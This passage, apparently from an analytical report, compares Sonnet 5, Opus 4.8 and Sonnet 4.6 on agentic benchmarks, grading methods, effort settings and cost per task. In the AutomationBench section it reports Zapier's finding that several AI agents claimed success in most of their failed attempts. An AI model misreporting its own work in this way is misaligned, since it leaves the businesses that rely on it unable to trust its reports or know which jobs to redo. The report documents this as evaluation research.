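Most tasks had the same result on all three attempts, so pass@1 varies fairly little between runs. Chance could produce a difference of up to about 4 points between two of these models. Sonnet 5's gain of 4.9 points and Opus 4.8's lead of 5.6 are both slightly larger than that. The 27% is much less certain because it is based on three tasks out of 11. One more or one fewer reliable task for Sonnet 5 would have changed it to 36% or 18%.

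About a quarter of the tasks are impossible to pass as published, and Anthropic left them in, so the highest achievable score is about 75%. If no model passed any of the faulty tasks, Sonnet 5 solved about 54% of the sound ones every time and Opus 4.8 about 64%. In that case, as on SWE-bench Pro, excluding the faulty tasks would not change the shares of Sonnet 4.6's gap to Opus 4.8 that Sonnet 5 closed.

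Anthropic also estimates that every Claude model scores about 3 points higher with its harness than with the original one, which matters only for comparisons with other companies' models. Anthropic noted in the Opus 4.8 card that Gemini 3.5 Flash led the public leaderboard with 56.5%. Without the extra 3 points, Opus 4.8 would be about level with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Sonnet 5 would be about 5 points behind.

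Sonnet 5 took an average of 26.0 turns per attempt, compared with 16.5 for Sonnet 4.6 and 24.5 for Opus 4.8. It used 58% more turns than Sonnet 4.6 and succeeded 10% more often. Extra turns don't guarantee reliability, though they may let a model check its work. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, had the highest Pass³ in Anthropic's table, 58.3%, and averaged 19.0 turns. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 32.0 turns and had the lowest, 28.7%.

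### AutomationBench

Zapier's AutomationBench tests whether an agent can complete a business process from start to finish. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) argues that earlier tests rarely combined three things such work requires: coordinating several applications, finding out how to operate them and following company policy. The agent works in a simulated company through APIs, interfaces that let one program read or change data in another. It has to search roughly 500 API functions for the ones it needs.

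Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives an example. A sale to a company called Meridian Corp has gone through, and the agent has to mark the deal as won and tell the right team. This takes more care than it seems to:

- The customer database has three companies with "Meridian" in their names.
- A spreadsheet lists two exchange rates, and only the newer one converts the €120,000 deal correctly, to $156,000.
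- An outdated row gives Meridian the wrong customer tier, which would send the notice to the wrong team.
- The rules for who gets the notice are in an email that the agent has to find. They also require a message to the support team if the customer has a serious unresolved complaint, and the complaint is filed under Meridian's parent company.

When the agent stops, a program checks six conditions. The right deal must be marked as won, two teams must have received emails with the correct details, and three other teams must not have received a notice. The agent fails the task if any condition is not met.

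Sonnet 5 passed 13.5% of Zapier's private tasks at max effort, two and a half times as many as Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports scores of 15.5% for Opus 4.8 and 9.9% for Opus 4.7 on the same leaderboard. Zapier says scores typically vary by no more than 1% between runs, so Sonnet 5's gain over Sonnet 4.6 is clearly real, but Opus 4.8's 2-point lead over Sonnet 5 is less certain. This is strong evidence for Anthropic's claim that Sonnet 5 is close to Opus 4.8, because an outside company ran the test on tasks it keeps secret.

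Both models still failed about six tasks in seven. When Zapier analyzed failed attempts, it found that an Opus model had reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%. Zapier doesn't say which Opus model it examined and gives no figure for Sonnet 5. A company that runs any of these agents unattended can't rely on the agent's own report to decide which jobs to redo.

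No model reached 10% when Shepard and Salimans published the test in April 2026, but newer models now score as high as 56.3% on Zapier's leaderboard. The low scores in June therefore weren't due to many of the tasks being impossible.

Sonnet 5 also scored much higher than Sonnet 4.6 on APEX-Agents, which tests long tasks in investment banking and management consulting. Mercor reports that Sonnet 5's single-attempt score was 9 to 16 points higher, which moved it from 15th place to 10th. Opus 4.8 had entered the ranking in second place a month earlier with 42.5%, according to Mercor's *Claude Opus 4.8 tops APEX-SWE, places 2nd on APEX-Agents*.

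### How all-or-nothing marking lowers the totals

A model that fails six tasks in seven may still do most of the work on each of them. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes a way of marking Zapier's private tasks that gives credit for partly completed tasks. It divides the conditions into objectives, which the agent must achieve, and guardrails, which hold at the start and which the agent must not break. The score is the share of objectives a model completes without breaking any guardrails. Opus 4.8 scored 48.5% on this measure, three times its all-or-nothing score.

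Separating the two kinds of condition is important because a simple average gives credit for doing nothing. In the Meridian example, three of the six conditions forbid sending a notice to the wrong team, so an agent that did nothing would score 50%.

Partial credit is a useful measure for a company whose employees will finish the job, because an agent that completes most of the steps saves them time. The strict score matters more when the agent works unattended, as on OSWorld 2.0.

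### The Legal Agent Benchmark

Tasks in Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark have even more conditions to meet. The agent gets a folder of emails, spreadsheets and other client documents, along with a short request like one a law firm partner might send to a junior lawyer. It has to produce a document, which a language model marks against criteria written by experts. Each task has between 23 and 194 criteria, with a median of 56, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them.

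Sonnet 5 met all the criteria on 8.92% of 1,235 public tasks, and Sonnet 4.6 did so on 8.00%. On average, the two models met almost the same share of criteria, 88.26% for Sonnet 5 and 88.48% for Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.8 was slightly ahead on both measures, with 9.62% and 89.01%.

The pass rate is far below the average score for the same reason as on FrontierCode, and each task here has many more conditions. An agent that averages 88.26% misses between six and seven criteria on a list of 56. If the criteria were independent, it would have to meet each one 98.8% of the time to meet all 56 half of the time (0.988⁵⁶ ≈ 0.5).

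Sonnet 5's mistakes aren't independent. If they were, and every task had 56 criteria, it would have completed only about one of the 1,235 tasks (0.8826⁵⁶ ≈ 0.0009). It completed about 110, so its mistakes must cluster, with some documents free of errors and others missing many criteria. This also explains how Sonnet 5 could complete more documents than Sonnet 4.6 without a higher average score. It did slightly better on tasks it could complete and slightly worse on the rest.

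Sonnet 5 completed only about 11 more tasks than Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.8 only about nine more than Sonnet 5. All three scored far below Mythos 5, for which Anthropic reported 16.91%. On legal work of this kind, Sonnet 5 is close to Opus 4.8 mainly because Sonnet 4.6 was already close.

#### Harvey's private tasks

The results are less flattering in Harvey's own test on private tasks, where Sonnet 5 completed 5.8% and Sonnet 4.6 completed 5.4%. The Sonnet 5 card has no score for Opus 4.8 on these tasks, but *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Launches, Sets New Legal AI Benchmarks* (Ding, 2026) gives 10.4% for Opus 4.8 and 7.1% for Opus 4.7. These are almost certainly private-task results too, because a table published by the website Brandrums lists the 10.4% beside scores for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 that match the private results in Anthropic's cards.

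On that basis, Opus 4.8 completed nearly twice as many private tasks as Sonnet 5, even though it was less than one point ahead on the public ones. Part of the difference may come from the harness, because Anthropic ran the public tasks on its own version, which had fewer tools than Harvey's. Chance could also explain most of Opus 4.8's lead on the private tasks, because the models had so few successes. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* page, which also describes the company's other tests, puts Harvey's private dataset at 120 tasks. The published scores are all consistent with two attempts per task, which would mean 14 successes for Sonnet 5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 25 for Opus 4.8.

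#### The effect of the grader

Marking against fixed criteria still involves some judgment, because a model has to decide whether a document meets each one. The default grader for the Legal Agent Benchmark is Sonnet 4.6, which therefore marked its own work as well as Sonnet 5's. It could also miss errors that the criteria didn't cover. In a later version, which Artificial Analysis built with Harvey, three models do the marking, and a document that contains a serious fabrication gets no credit even if it meets every criterion.

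HealthBench Professional, a medical test in the same card, shows how much the choice of grader can matter. It has 525 conversations written by doctors, and a model marks the replies against a list of criteria, with partial credit. Sonnet 5 scored 57.8%, and Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gives that model 55.8%, but the two scores came from different graders. Anthropic had changed the grader from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 4.6's own score rose from 41.7% to 44.2%. If Opus 4.8's score rose by the same amount, it would be 58.3%, about level with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 still beat Sonnet 4.6 by a large margin, 13.6 points with the same grader.

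### OfficeQA

Each OfficeQA question has one exact answer, so marking it requires no such judgment. The data company Databricks built the benchmark from old issues of the US Treasury Bulletin, a government publication full of financial tables. The agent has to find the right tables and calculate a figure from them, and it can use code. OfficeQA Pro is a harder subset of 133 questions.

Sonnet 5 closed about half of the gap on both versions, but Opus 4.8's scores come from single trials. On Pro, Opus 4.8 gave 88 correct answers (66.2%), while Sonnet 5 averaged 79. Chance could shift the score on a single trial of this length by up to about 8 points, slightly more than Opus 4.8's 6.8-point lead. But Opus 4.7 scored 65.0% under the same conditions, which makes it less likely that the lead is due to chance alone.

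At max effort, both Sonnets reasoned at such length that they hit the limit on output per turn in about 9–15% of attempts, and Anthropic counted those attempts as wrong. That share is larger than Opus 4.8's lead on either version, so a higher limit might have narrowed the gap. Anthropic doesn't report how often Opus 4.8 hit the limit.

Anthropic also made the task easier than it would be in many offices by selecting the relevant documents beforehand and giving the models the extracted text, according to its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In Databricks' own test of OfficeQA Pro, models read the pages as images, and Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 scored 48.1% there. The format of the documents therefore lowered Opus 4.8's score by about 18 points, far more than the gap between it and Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's harness. Sonnet 5 might lose even more, since it also trailed Opus 4.8 on charts and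 other images. Both models would probably score lower on a company's scanned documents than they did in Anthropic's card.

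## Professional work judged by side-by-side comparison

Fixed criteria can catch a wrong figure in a slide deck, but they can't easily show which of two decks a manager would prefer. Three tests therefore asked a judge to choose between two models' work on the same task. Sonnet 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on all three, which is the strongest evidence for Anthropic's claim that the two models are close. The results call for caution because the judges were language models and Sonnet 5 took far more turns than Opus 4.8.

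| | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1395 | 1618 | 1615 | 101% |
| AA-Briefcase | – | 1393 | 1352 | – |
| Real-World Finance v2 | 1000 | 1219 | 1222 | 99% |

These scores are Elo ratings, which are best known from chess. Only the difference between two ratings on the same test is meaningful, so Sonnet 5's 1618 on one test and 1219 on another doesn't mean it did better on the first.

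### From two documents to a rating

GDPval-AA v2 uses 220 tasks from 44 occupations, all published by OpenAI. The agent can run commands and browse the web, and it must submit finished files such as documents, slides or spreadsheets. In an example on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page, the agent has to make a one-page stage plan for a touring band, with icons for every amplifier, microphone and monitor speaker, and with the speakers numbered counterclockwise from one side of the stage. If one model draws an attractive plan with the speakers in the wrong order and another draws a correct but cluttered one, the judge has to decide which is better overall.

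Artificial Analysis labels the two submissions A and B at random, so the judge doesn't know which model made which. It then gives the judge the task, the reference files and both submissions, converted into text and images. A tie counts as half a win for each side. After many such comparisons, a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model finds the ratings that make the observed results most likely. If *d* is one model's rating minus the other's, then:

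expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Sonnet 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 3 points, which gives it an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−3/400)), or 50.4%. It leads Sonnet 4.6 by 223 points, which gives it an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−223/400)), or 78%.

Artificial Analysis set human performance at 1000 on this scale. Taken literally, the formula implies that the judges would prefer Sonnet 5's work to a human professional's about 97% of the time, though a paying client might not share their preferences.

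### How firm the tie is

A 3-point lead is too small to show which model is better. On the current GDPval-AA leaderboard, the 95% margins for the top models are between 18 and 27 points either way. If June's margins were similar, the margin on the difference between two models would be about 31 points, and Sonnet 5's true win rate against Opus 4.8 could be from 46% to 55%. That range would still rule out a large lead for either model.

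The ratings also change when Artificial Analysis adds new models and comparisons. Opus 4.8 was rated 1638 on 16 June (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Over the next two weeks, its rating fell by 23 points and Fable 5's fell by 35, although neither model had changed. The gap between them shrank by 12 points, which is four times Sonnet 5's lead over Opus 4.8.

### Projects with thousands of messages

AA-Briefcase tests longer and messier work. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 private tasks in four projects, each modeled on several weeks of work in a field such as data science or corporate strategy. Together, the projects have nearly 2,000 source files, some of which contradict each other. The files include exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages.

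A typical task is to produce a financial model or a board presentation from this material. The model does each task in a separate run and doesn't carry over its own earlier work, so the test doesn't show whether an agent could manage a project for weeks.

Artificial Analysis combines three kinds of marking into one rating:

- A list of pass-or-fail criteria covers whether the model followed the instructions, found requirements hidden in the files and reached the right conclusions.
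- A side-by-side comparison covers the quality of the analysis.
- A second side-by-side comparison covers how professional the result looks.

Sonnet 5 may have been slightly ahead of Opus 4.8. Its 41-point lead implies a win rate of about 56%, which Anthropic calls a statistical tie without giving the margin of error. On the latest leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, the margins of error are only about 10 points, well below a 41-point lead. But Artificial Analysis has changed how it fits the ratings since June, so the earlier margins may have been wider.

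Neither model does this work well by an employer's standards. When the test came out, the leading model, Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

### The finance test and a win rate that doesn't fit

Anthropic wrote the 294 tasks in Real-World Finance v2, which involve building and auditing financial models, valuing companies and preparing documents for clients. Opus 4.8 compared the results in pairs, some of which included its own.

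Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as statistically tied with both Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7, which scored 1207. Sonnet 5's 219-point rating lead over Sonnet 4.6 should give it about 78% of the wins, but Anthropic reports 69%, which corresponds to a 139-point lead. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

The fitting method is a plausible cause. Anthropic held four models, including Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, at their previously published ratings and fitted Sonnet 5 around them. This kind of fit makes Sonnet 5's total wins match the total that the ratings predict, so if it won less often than predicted against Sonnet 4.6, it must have won more often than predicted against another model. If it faced Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 equally often and made up the whole shortfall against Opus 4.8, it would have beaten Opus 4.8 about 59% of the time.

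Ties could also explain the difference. If the 69% counts only outright wins and the fit counts each tie as half a win, ties in about 18% of the comparisons would be enough. Anthropic doesn't say whether its grader could declare a tie.

Sonnet 5's tie with Opus 4.8 depends on the same fit. If we used only the 69% win rate, Sonnet 5 would be rated 1139 and would have closed 63% of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, instead of 99%. Direct results between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 would help settle the question, but Anthropic doesn't report them.

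### What the judges might favor

A model acting as judge may prefer its own work. Opus 4.8 judged the finance test, so that bias would have helped it and hurt Sonnet 5, and their tie is, if anything, slightly in Sonnet 5's favor. A general preference for Claude models would matter a lot in a comparison with GPT-5.5, but it should mostly cancel out between two Claude models.

GDPval-AA v2 currently uses three judge models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and one of the three judges each comparison. Artificial Analysis checked a similar panel on its version of Harvey's legal test and found "minimal bias" towards the judges' own model families. This is only indirect evidence about GDPval-AA v2, because the test and the judges were different.

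The earlier version of GDPval-AA offers another check, because a single Google model judged it. The systems-analysis.ru wiki article *GDPval-AA v2* reports that Opus 4.8 led Sonnet 4.6 by 214 points on that version. The lead was 220 points on version 2, which used the mixed panel, so changing the judges made almost no difference to the gap between these two models.

Polish is harder to rule out as an influence on the judgments. The wiki article also summarizes OpenAI's 2025 study of the original GDPval tasks, in which human experts did the judging. Claude Opus 4.1 came first and stood out for formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate. If experienced professionals reward good layout, model judges probably do too.

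AA-Briefcase scores presentation separately from substance. Sonnet 5 beat Opus 4.8 on the pass-or-fail criteria and on analysis but was slightly worse on presentation, so presentation can't explain Sonnet 5's rating on that test. GDPval-AA v2 and the finance test have no published breakdown of this kind.

The length of a submission could also affect the results. On AA-Briefcase, the judges of analytical quality look for the more "thorough" submission, which may favor the longer one. Anthropic reports length-adjusted scores for the medical test HealthBench, but neither company describes an adjustment for these three tests. A model that works for longer may well write more, so this bias would probably help Sonnet 5. We can't estimate by how much without knowing the lengths of the documents.

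Judges also make random mistakes. In OpenAI's study, an automated grader agreed with human experts about 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other about 71% of the time. Random mistakes pull every win rate towards 50%. If a judge picks the worse document one time in five, a model whose document is better in 60% of comparisons will win only 56%. This could hide a small lead for Opus 4.8, but probably not a large one, since the same judges put Sonnet 5 well ahead of Sonnet 4.6 and 165 points behind Fable 5.

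### Sonnet and Opus at other releases

Anthropic's Sonnet models have a habit of matching its Opus models on these tests. In February, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) reported that the new Sonnet had edged past Opus 4.6, by less than the margin of error. The newest pair are close too:

| Test | Sonnet | Opus | Sonnet's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v1, February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6: 1633 | Opus 4.6: 1606 | +27 |
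| GDPval-AA v2, June 2026 | Sonnet 5: 1618 | Opus 4.8: 1615 | +3 |
| AA-Briefcase, June 2026 | Sonnet 5: 1393 | Opus 4.8: 1352 | +41 |
| GDPval-AA v2.1, late 2026 | Sonnet 5.5: 1838 | Opus 5.5: 1866 | −28 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1, late 2026 | Sonnet 5.5: 1811 | Opus 5.5: 1796 | +15 |

The February tie didn't hold for every kind of office work. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 scored 7.4 points higher than Sonnet 4.6 on Toolathlon, where a script checks the result. Sonnet 5 also trails Opus 4.8 on Toolathlon and the other office tests with fixed criteria.

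One explanation is that a judge reading a whole document can overlook a small mistake in thorough work, while a script that requires every detail will fail it. If so, Sonnet 5 is a better substitute for Opus 4.8 on work that someone will correct afterwards. AA-Briefcase fits this explanation, because a model gets credit for each criterion it meets.

### Skill or persistence

On AA-Briefcase, Sonnet 5 averaged 183 turns per task, compared with 55 for Opus 4.8 and 67 for Fable 5, which outscored both. Artificial Analysis found that Sonnet 5 used about three times as many turns as Sonnet 4.6 on this test and GDPval-AA. Sonnet 5 may therefore match Opus 4.8 by working longer, with less skill at each step.

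Working longer can raise a rating. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reports that changing only the effort level, from low to max, raised Opus 5's GDPval-AA v2 rating by 407 points while its output grew about eightfold. By the rating formula, Opus 5 at max effort would beat itself at low effort 91% of the time. Eightfold growth is three doublings, so each doubling of output corresponds to roughly 136 points on average. A threefold difference in turns could therefore easily hide a real difference in skill between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

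The February tie fits this account. Sonnet 4.6 used 280 million tokens on the test and Opus 4.6 used 160 million.

Two weeks before Sonnet 5 came out, Artificial Analysis also raised the limit on GDPval-AA from 100 turns per task to 250. AA-Briefcase allows 500. A model that averages 183 turns per task would often have run out under the 100-turn limit.

But extra turns don't help every model. When it launched AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis found no strong correlation between the number of turns and performance. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged about 88 turns and wrote more than any other model, yet scored about 720 points below Fable 5.

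Sonnet 4.6 is an even better counterexample. At max effort, it took 13.5 minutes per task across Artificial Analysis' whole set of tests, compared with 6.4 for Opus 4.8, and it still scored 220 points below Opus 4.8 on GDPval-AA v2. Since Sonnet 4.6 already worked for a long time, Sonnet 5 must be getting more out of its work as well as doing more of it.

How a model uses its turns seems to matter more than how many it takes. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5 looked at images of its files about 21 times per task and Opus 4.8 about 12 times, and these two led on presentation. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely looked at images of its files and often submitted them without looking at them at all. Anthropic doesn't say how Sonnet 5 used its 183 turns. The self-checking that early testers described to Anthropic would use many turns and improve the result.

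There is a good case for counting this persistence as part of Sonnet 5's ability. Opus 4.8 had the same 500 turns, and Artificial Analysis ran it at max effort too, but it usually stopped on its own much sooner. If Sonnet 5 opens its finished spreadsheet, finds a broken chart and fixes it, the customer gets a better spreadsheet.

The argument is strongest for work that can run overnight and weaker when someone is waiting for the answer. The extra turns can also cancel out Sonnet 5's lower price per token. Artificial Analysis measured both of Sonnet 5's ties with Opus 4.8 at max effort, and on GDPval-AA Sonnet 5 takes about six times as many turns at max as at low. It may not match Opus 4.8 at high, the default effort level.

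## Effort settings, token use and cost per task

Anthropic promised near-Opus performance "at lower prices". Sonnet 5's tokens cost much less than Opus 4.8's, but it uses more of them. At max effort and the price Anthropic planned to charge from September, the average task would have cost about 15% more with Sonnet 5 than with Opus 4.8. Anthropic then cancelled the price rise, which left Sonnet 5 cheaper per task on most published figures, though by much less than the difference in token prices.

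### How an agent's bill adds up

Anthropic charges separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes, including its thinking. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) gives these list prices per million tokens on 31 August:

| | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $3.00 | $2.00 | $5.00 |
| Input saved to a five-minute cache | $3.75 | $2.50 | $6.25 |
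| Input reused from the cache | $0.30 | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Output | $15.00 | $10.00 | $25.00 |

A model keeps no memory between turns, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time. Caching makes this less expensive because text reused from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price.

Even with this discount, long runs get expensive. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, the model rereads 380,000 tokens over 20 turns, which costs about 8 cents at Sonnet 5's cache price. Over 60 turns, it rereads 3.54 million tokens, which costs about 71 cents, or about nine times as much for three times as many turns.

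Every Sonnet 5 price in the table is 40% of the Opus 4.8 price. If both models use the same mix of new input, cached input and output, Sonnet 5 costs less as long as it uses fewer than 2.5 times as many tokens. At the prices Anthropic originally planned, $3 for input and $15 for output, the limit would have been about 1.7 times.

Cost per task is the average bill for one attempt, so it reflects both the price per token and the number of tokens used. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, argued that cost per task matters more than cost per token.

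### The Intelligence Index at launch

Artificial Analysis combines results from several tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. At max effort, Sonnet 5 scored 53, compared with 47 for Sonnet 4.6 and 56 for Opus 4.8, so it closed about two-thirds of the gap. Artificial Analysis also calculated the average cost of a task in the index and found that Sonnet 5 was the most expensive of the three at $3/$15:

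| | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 47 | 53 | 56 |
| Cost per task at launch, with Sonnet 5 at $3/$15 | about $1.20 | $2.29 | about $1.97 |
| Cost per task in July, with Sonnet 5 at $2/$10 | – | $1.53 | $1.80 |

The launch costs for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 come from The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases*, which reported on the same test.

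Sonnet 5 cost nearly twice as much per task as Sonnet 4.6 at the same price per token, because it used more tokens. It wrote about 40% more output tokens per task, which alone would have raised the cost by at most 40%. Much of the remaining increase probably came from rereading earlier context, since Sonnet 5 took about three times as many turns as Sonnet 4.6 on the two tests of professional work.

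### The price rise that Anthropic cancelled

Sonnet 5 launched at an introductory price of $2/$10, which was due to rise on 1 September to $3/$15, the same as Sonnet 4.6. On 10 August, Anthropic made the introductory price permanent.

The permanent price is two-thirds of the planned price for every type of token. Two-thirds of $2.29 is $1.53, the figure Artificial Analysis published in July, during the introductory offer. It also listed Opus 4.8 at $1.80 that month, down from $1.97 in June. It didn't explain the drop, and Opus 4.8's token prices hadn't changed.

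Sonnet 5 cost 15% or 22% less per task than Opus 4.8 at max effort, depending on which Opus figure we use, although its list price is 60% lower. It cost about 28% more per task than Sonnet 4.6, even though Sonnet 5 has a lower price per token.

The phrase "at lower prices" was always true of the price per token. Whole tasks at max effort also cost less at the introductory price, but that would have stopped being true in September if Anthropic had kept to its pricing plan.

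### What the new tokenizer does to the price

Sonnet 5's tokenizer splits the same text into more tokens than Sonnet 4.6's does. Anthropic's launch page put the count at roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times Sonnet 4.6's, depending on the type of content, according to MCP Directory's *Claude Sonnet 5, Explained*.

At the top of that range, text that takes a million tokens with Sonnet 4.6 takes 1.35 million with Sonnet 5. At $2 per million input tokens, Sonnet 5 costs $2.70 to read that text, compared with $3 for Sonnet 4.6. That is a saving of only 10%, although the price per token fell by 33%. At $3 per million tokens, reading the same text with Sonnet 5 would cost $4.05, or 35% more than with Sonnet 4.6.

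On release day, Willison counted the tokens in a few documents himself. Applying the prices to his ratios gives the cost of input text that Sonnet 4.6 would count as a million tokens:

| Document | Ratio | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 at $2 | Sonnet 5 at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, English | 1.42 | $3.00 | $2.84 | $4.26 |
| The same, Spanish | 1.33 | $3.00 | $2.66 | $3.99 |
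| A long Python file | 1.27 | $3.00 | $2.54 | $3.81 |
| The declaration in Chinese | 1.01 | $3.00 | $2.02 | $3.03 |

The English ratio is above Anthropic's range, though it comes from a single document. Sonnet 5 would cost more than Sonnet 4.6 for the same text only if the ratio were above 1.5.

The tokenizer matters less in the comparison with Opus. Willison's counts for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.7 differed by no more than six tokens per document, so the two models seem to split text almost the same way, and Opus 4.8 probably does too.

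Measured costs per task already include the tokenizer's effect, so adding another 35% to the $1.53 would count it twice. The tokenizer may also explain most of Sonnet 5's extra output. If it splits the same text into 30% more tokens, a model that writes 40% more tokens is writing only about 8% more text (1.4 / 1.3 ≈ 1.08).

If a request doesn't specify a thinking setting, Sonnet 4.6 answers without thinking, but Sonnet 5 uses adaptive thinking, according to Anthropic's migration guide. A company that moves such requests to Sonnet 5 without turning thinking off will therefore start paying for thinking tokens.

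### The charge of a hidden price rise

The Decoder argued that Anthropic was raising prices without changing its advertised rates. It pointed to Opus 4.7, which kept Opus 4.6's price but used a new tokenizer. One developer measured 1.325 to 1.47 times as many tokens with Opus 4.7, and an analysis of more than 483 user submissions found 37.4% more tokens per request. The Decoder wrote that Sonnet 5's tendency to work longer made the problem worse, and it called on AI companies to publish the cost of a standard task. Willison made a narrower complaint, describing Sonnet 5's tokenizer as "effectively a 30% price increase".

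Both were writing when Anthropic still planned to charge $3/$15 for Sonnet 5 after the introductory period. MCP Directory calculated that a job using 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens on Sonnet 4.6 cost $0.60. If Sonnet 5 read and wrote the same text, the job would cost $0.54 during the introductory period and $0.81 afterwards.

Anthropic's decision in August resolved the complaint about Sonnet 5's tokenizer, because the same text now costs less than it did with Sonnet 4.6. The complaint about longer work still applies at max effort, where a task costs 28% more. Customers get a better model for that money and can choose a lower effort level, so it isn't simply a price rise. But a company that budgeted from the price list would still spend more than it planned at max effort.

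Anthropic described the tokenizer in its developer documentation on release day, and its system card charted cost per task at the full $3/$15 price, so "hidden" was too strong a word even in June. SoftwareSeni's *Why Claude Sonnet 5 Costs More Than Its Per-Token Price Suggests* quotes Anthropic as calling the switch from Sonnet 4.6 "roughly cost-neutral" at the introductory price. That was fair as a description of the tokenizer's effect, but it didn't account for the model taking three times as many turns.

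### Effort curves on CursorBench

The comparisons so far are at max effort, which most customers don't use. Anthropic also published charts that plot a model's score against its average cost per task at each effort level. Each model's points form a curve, and at any given cost, the model with the higher curve is the better buy.

Anthropic used prices of $3/$15 for both Sonnets in its CursorBench and FrontierCode charts, so the charts now overstate Sonnet 5's cost. Because their cost scale is logarithmic, the price cut shifts Sonnet 5's whole curve to the left without changing its shape.

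The table below uses the numbers Cursor publishes for its own curves. They come from version 3.2 of CursorBench, in which scores differ slightly from those in Anthropic's card. Cursor published these costs before updating Sonnet 5's price, so the third column reduces them by a third.

| Effort | Sonnet 5 score | Sonnet 5 cost at $2/$10 | Sonnet 5 cost at $3/$15 | Opus 4.8 score | Opus 4.8 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
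| Low | 47.7% | $0.87 | $1.30 | 53.1% | $2.02 |
| Medium | 52.4% | $1.44 | $2.16 | 56.1% | $2.81 |
| High | 56.9% | $2.13 | $3.19 | 58.0% | $3.15 |
| Xhigh | 58.7% | $2.77 | $4.16 | 59.4% | $4.50 |
| Max | 61.5% | $4.30 | $6.45 | 62.3% | $5.77 |

At $3/$15, Opus 4.8 was the better buy for people willing to spend about $2 or more per task. It performed better than Sonnet 5 and cost less when Opus ran at low effort and Sonnet at medium, when both ran at high, and when both ran at max. Sonnet 5 was useful mainly for people who wanted to spend less than $2.02 per task, the minimum for Opus 4.8.

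The price cut reverses this. At about $2.80 per task, Sonnet 5 now scores 58.7% at xhigh effort and Opus 4.8 scores 56.1% at medium. Opus 4.8 is the better choice only for customers who want its top score of 62.3%, which is 0.8 points above Sonnet 5's best and costs 34% more. Cursor warns that small differences in score may not mean anything, so few customers would have a good reason to pay the extra.

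The table also shows that Sonnet 5 is closer to Opus 4.8 at higher effort settings. Opus 4.8 leads by about one point at high, xhigh and max, but by 3.7 points at medium and 5.4 at low. At least on this test, the gap at the default setting is about the same as at max. Customers who lower the effort to save money lose more points with Sonnet 5 than with Opus 4.8.

Sonnet 5 stays close to Opus 4.8 partly by taking more steps. At max effort, it averaged 86 steps and wrote about 93,000 tokens per task, while Opus 4.8 averaged 44 steps and wrote about 71,000 tokens. Sonnet 5 wrote only about 30% more, but its cost at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens implies that it used nearly 1.9 times as many tokens overall, weighted by price. Rereading probably accounts for much of this difference too.

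### The other charts

#### BrowseComp and the replaced chart

On release day, Anthropic replaced a BrowseComp chart that had understated Sonnet 5's performance because it used a simpler method. The corrected chart showed Sonnet 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8 and further ahead of Sonnet 4.6 than before, according to an update to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026).

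Some users were suspicious, and MCP Directory quotes a Reddit comment accusing Anthropic of changing its method to make the new model "look strong". The timing was unfortunate, but Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because the corrected chart uses the same method as the 84.7% score in the card and the first chart did not.

Anthropic says Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 have comparable accuracy on BrowseComp "for a given task cost". If Anthropic calculated that cost at $3/$15 here as well, Sonnet 5 now gives the same accuracy for a third less money. If it used the introductory price, the two models cost the same for the same accuracy. Either way, cost is no reason to choose Opus 4.8 for this kind of search.

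#### OSWorld-Verified

According to Anthropic's announcement, Sonnet 5 is much more cost-efficient than Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort on BrowseComp and OSWorld-Verified, and it covers a wider range of costs and scores than Opus 4.8. For desktop work, Sonnet 5 is therefore the natural choice for users who want a cheap agent and can accept more failures. Of the three models, only Opus 4.8 scores above 81.2%, so customers who need the extra two points have to pay for Opus.

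#### FrontierCode and Humanity's Last Exam

For FrontierCode, Anthropic calculated costs from Cognition's token counts. Sonnet 5 scored at least as well as Opus 4.8 at max effort on this test, so it is better value unless it used more than about 2.5 times as many tokens as Opus 4.8.

The same limit applies to Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where the two models tied at max effort. Without tools, Opus 4.8 led by 6.6 points, so a customer would have to decide what the extra correct answers were worth. Each plotted point in Anthropic's chart of this exam by effort level comes from a single run, so small bumps in the curves could easily be due to chance.

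#### Harder tasks

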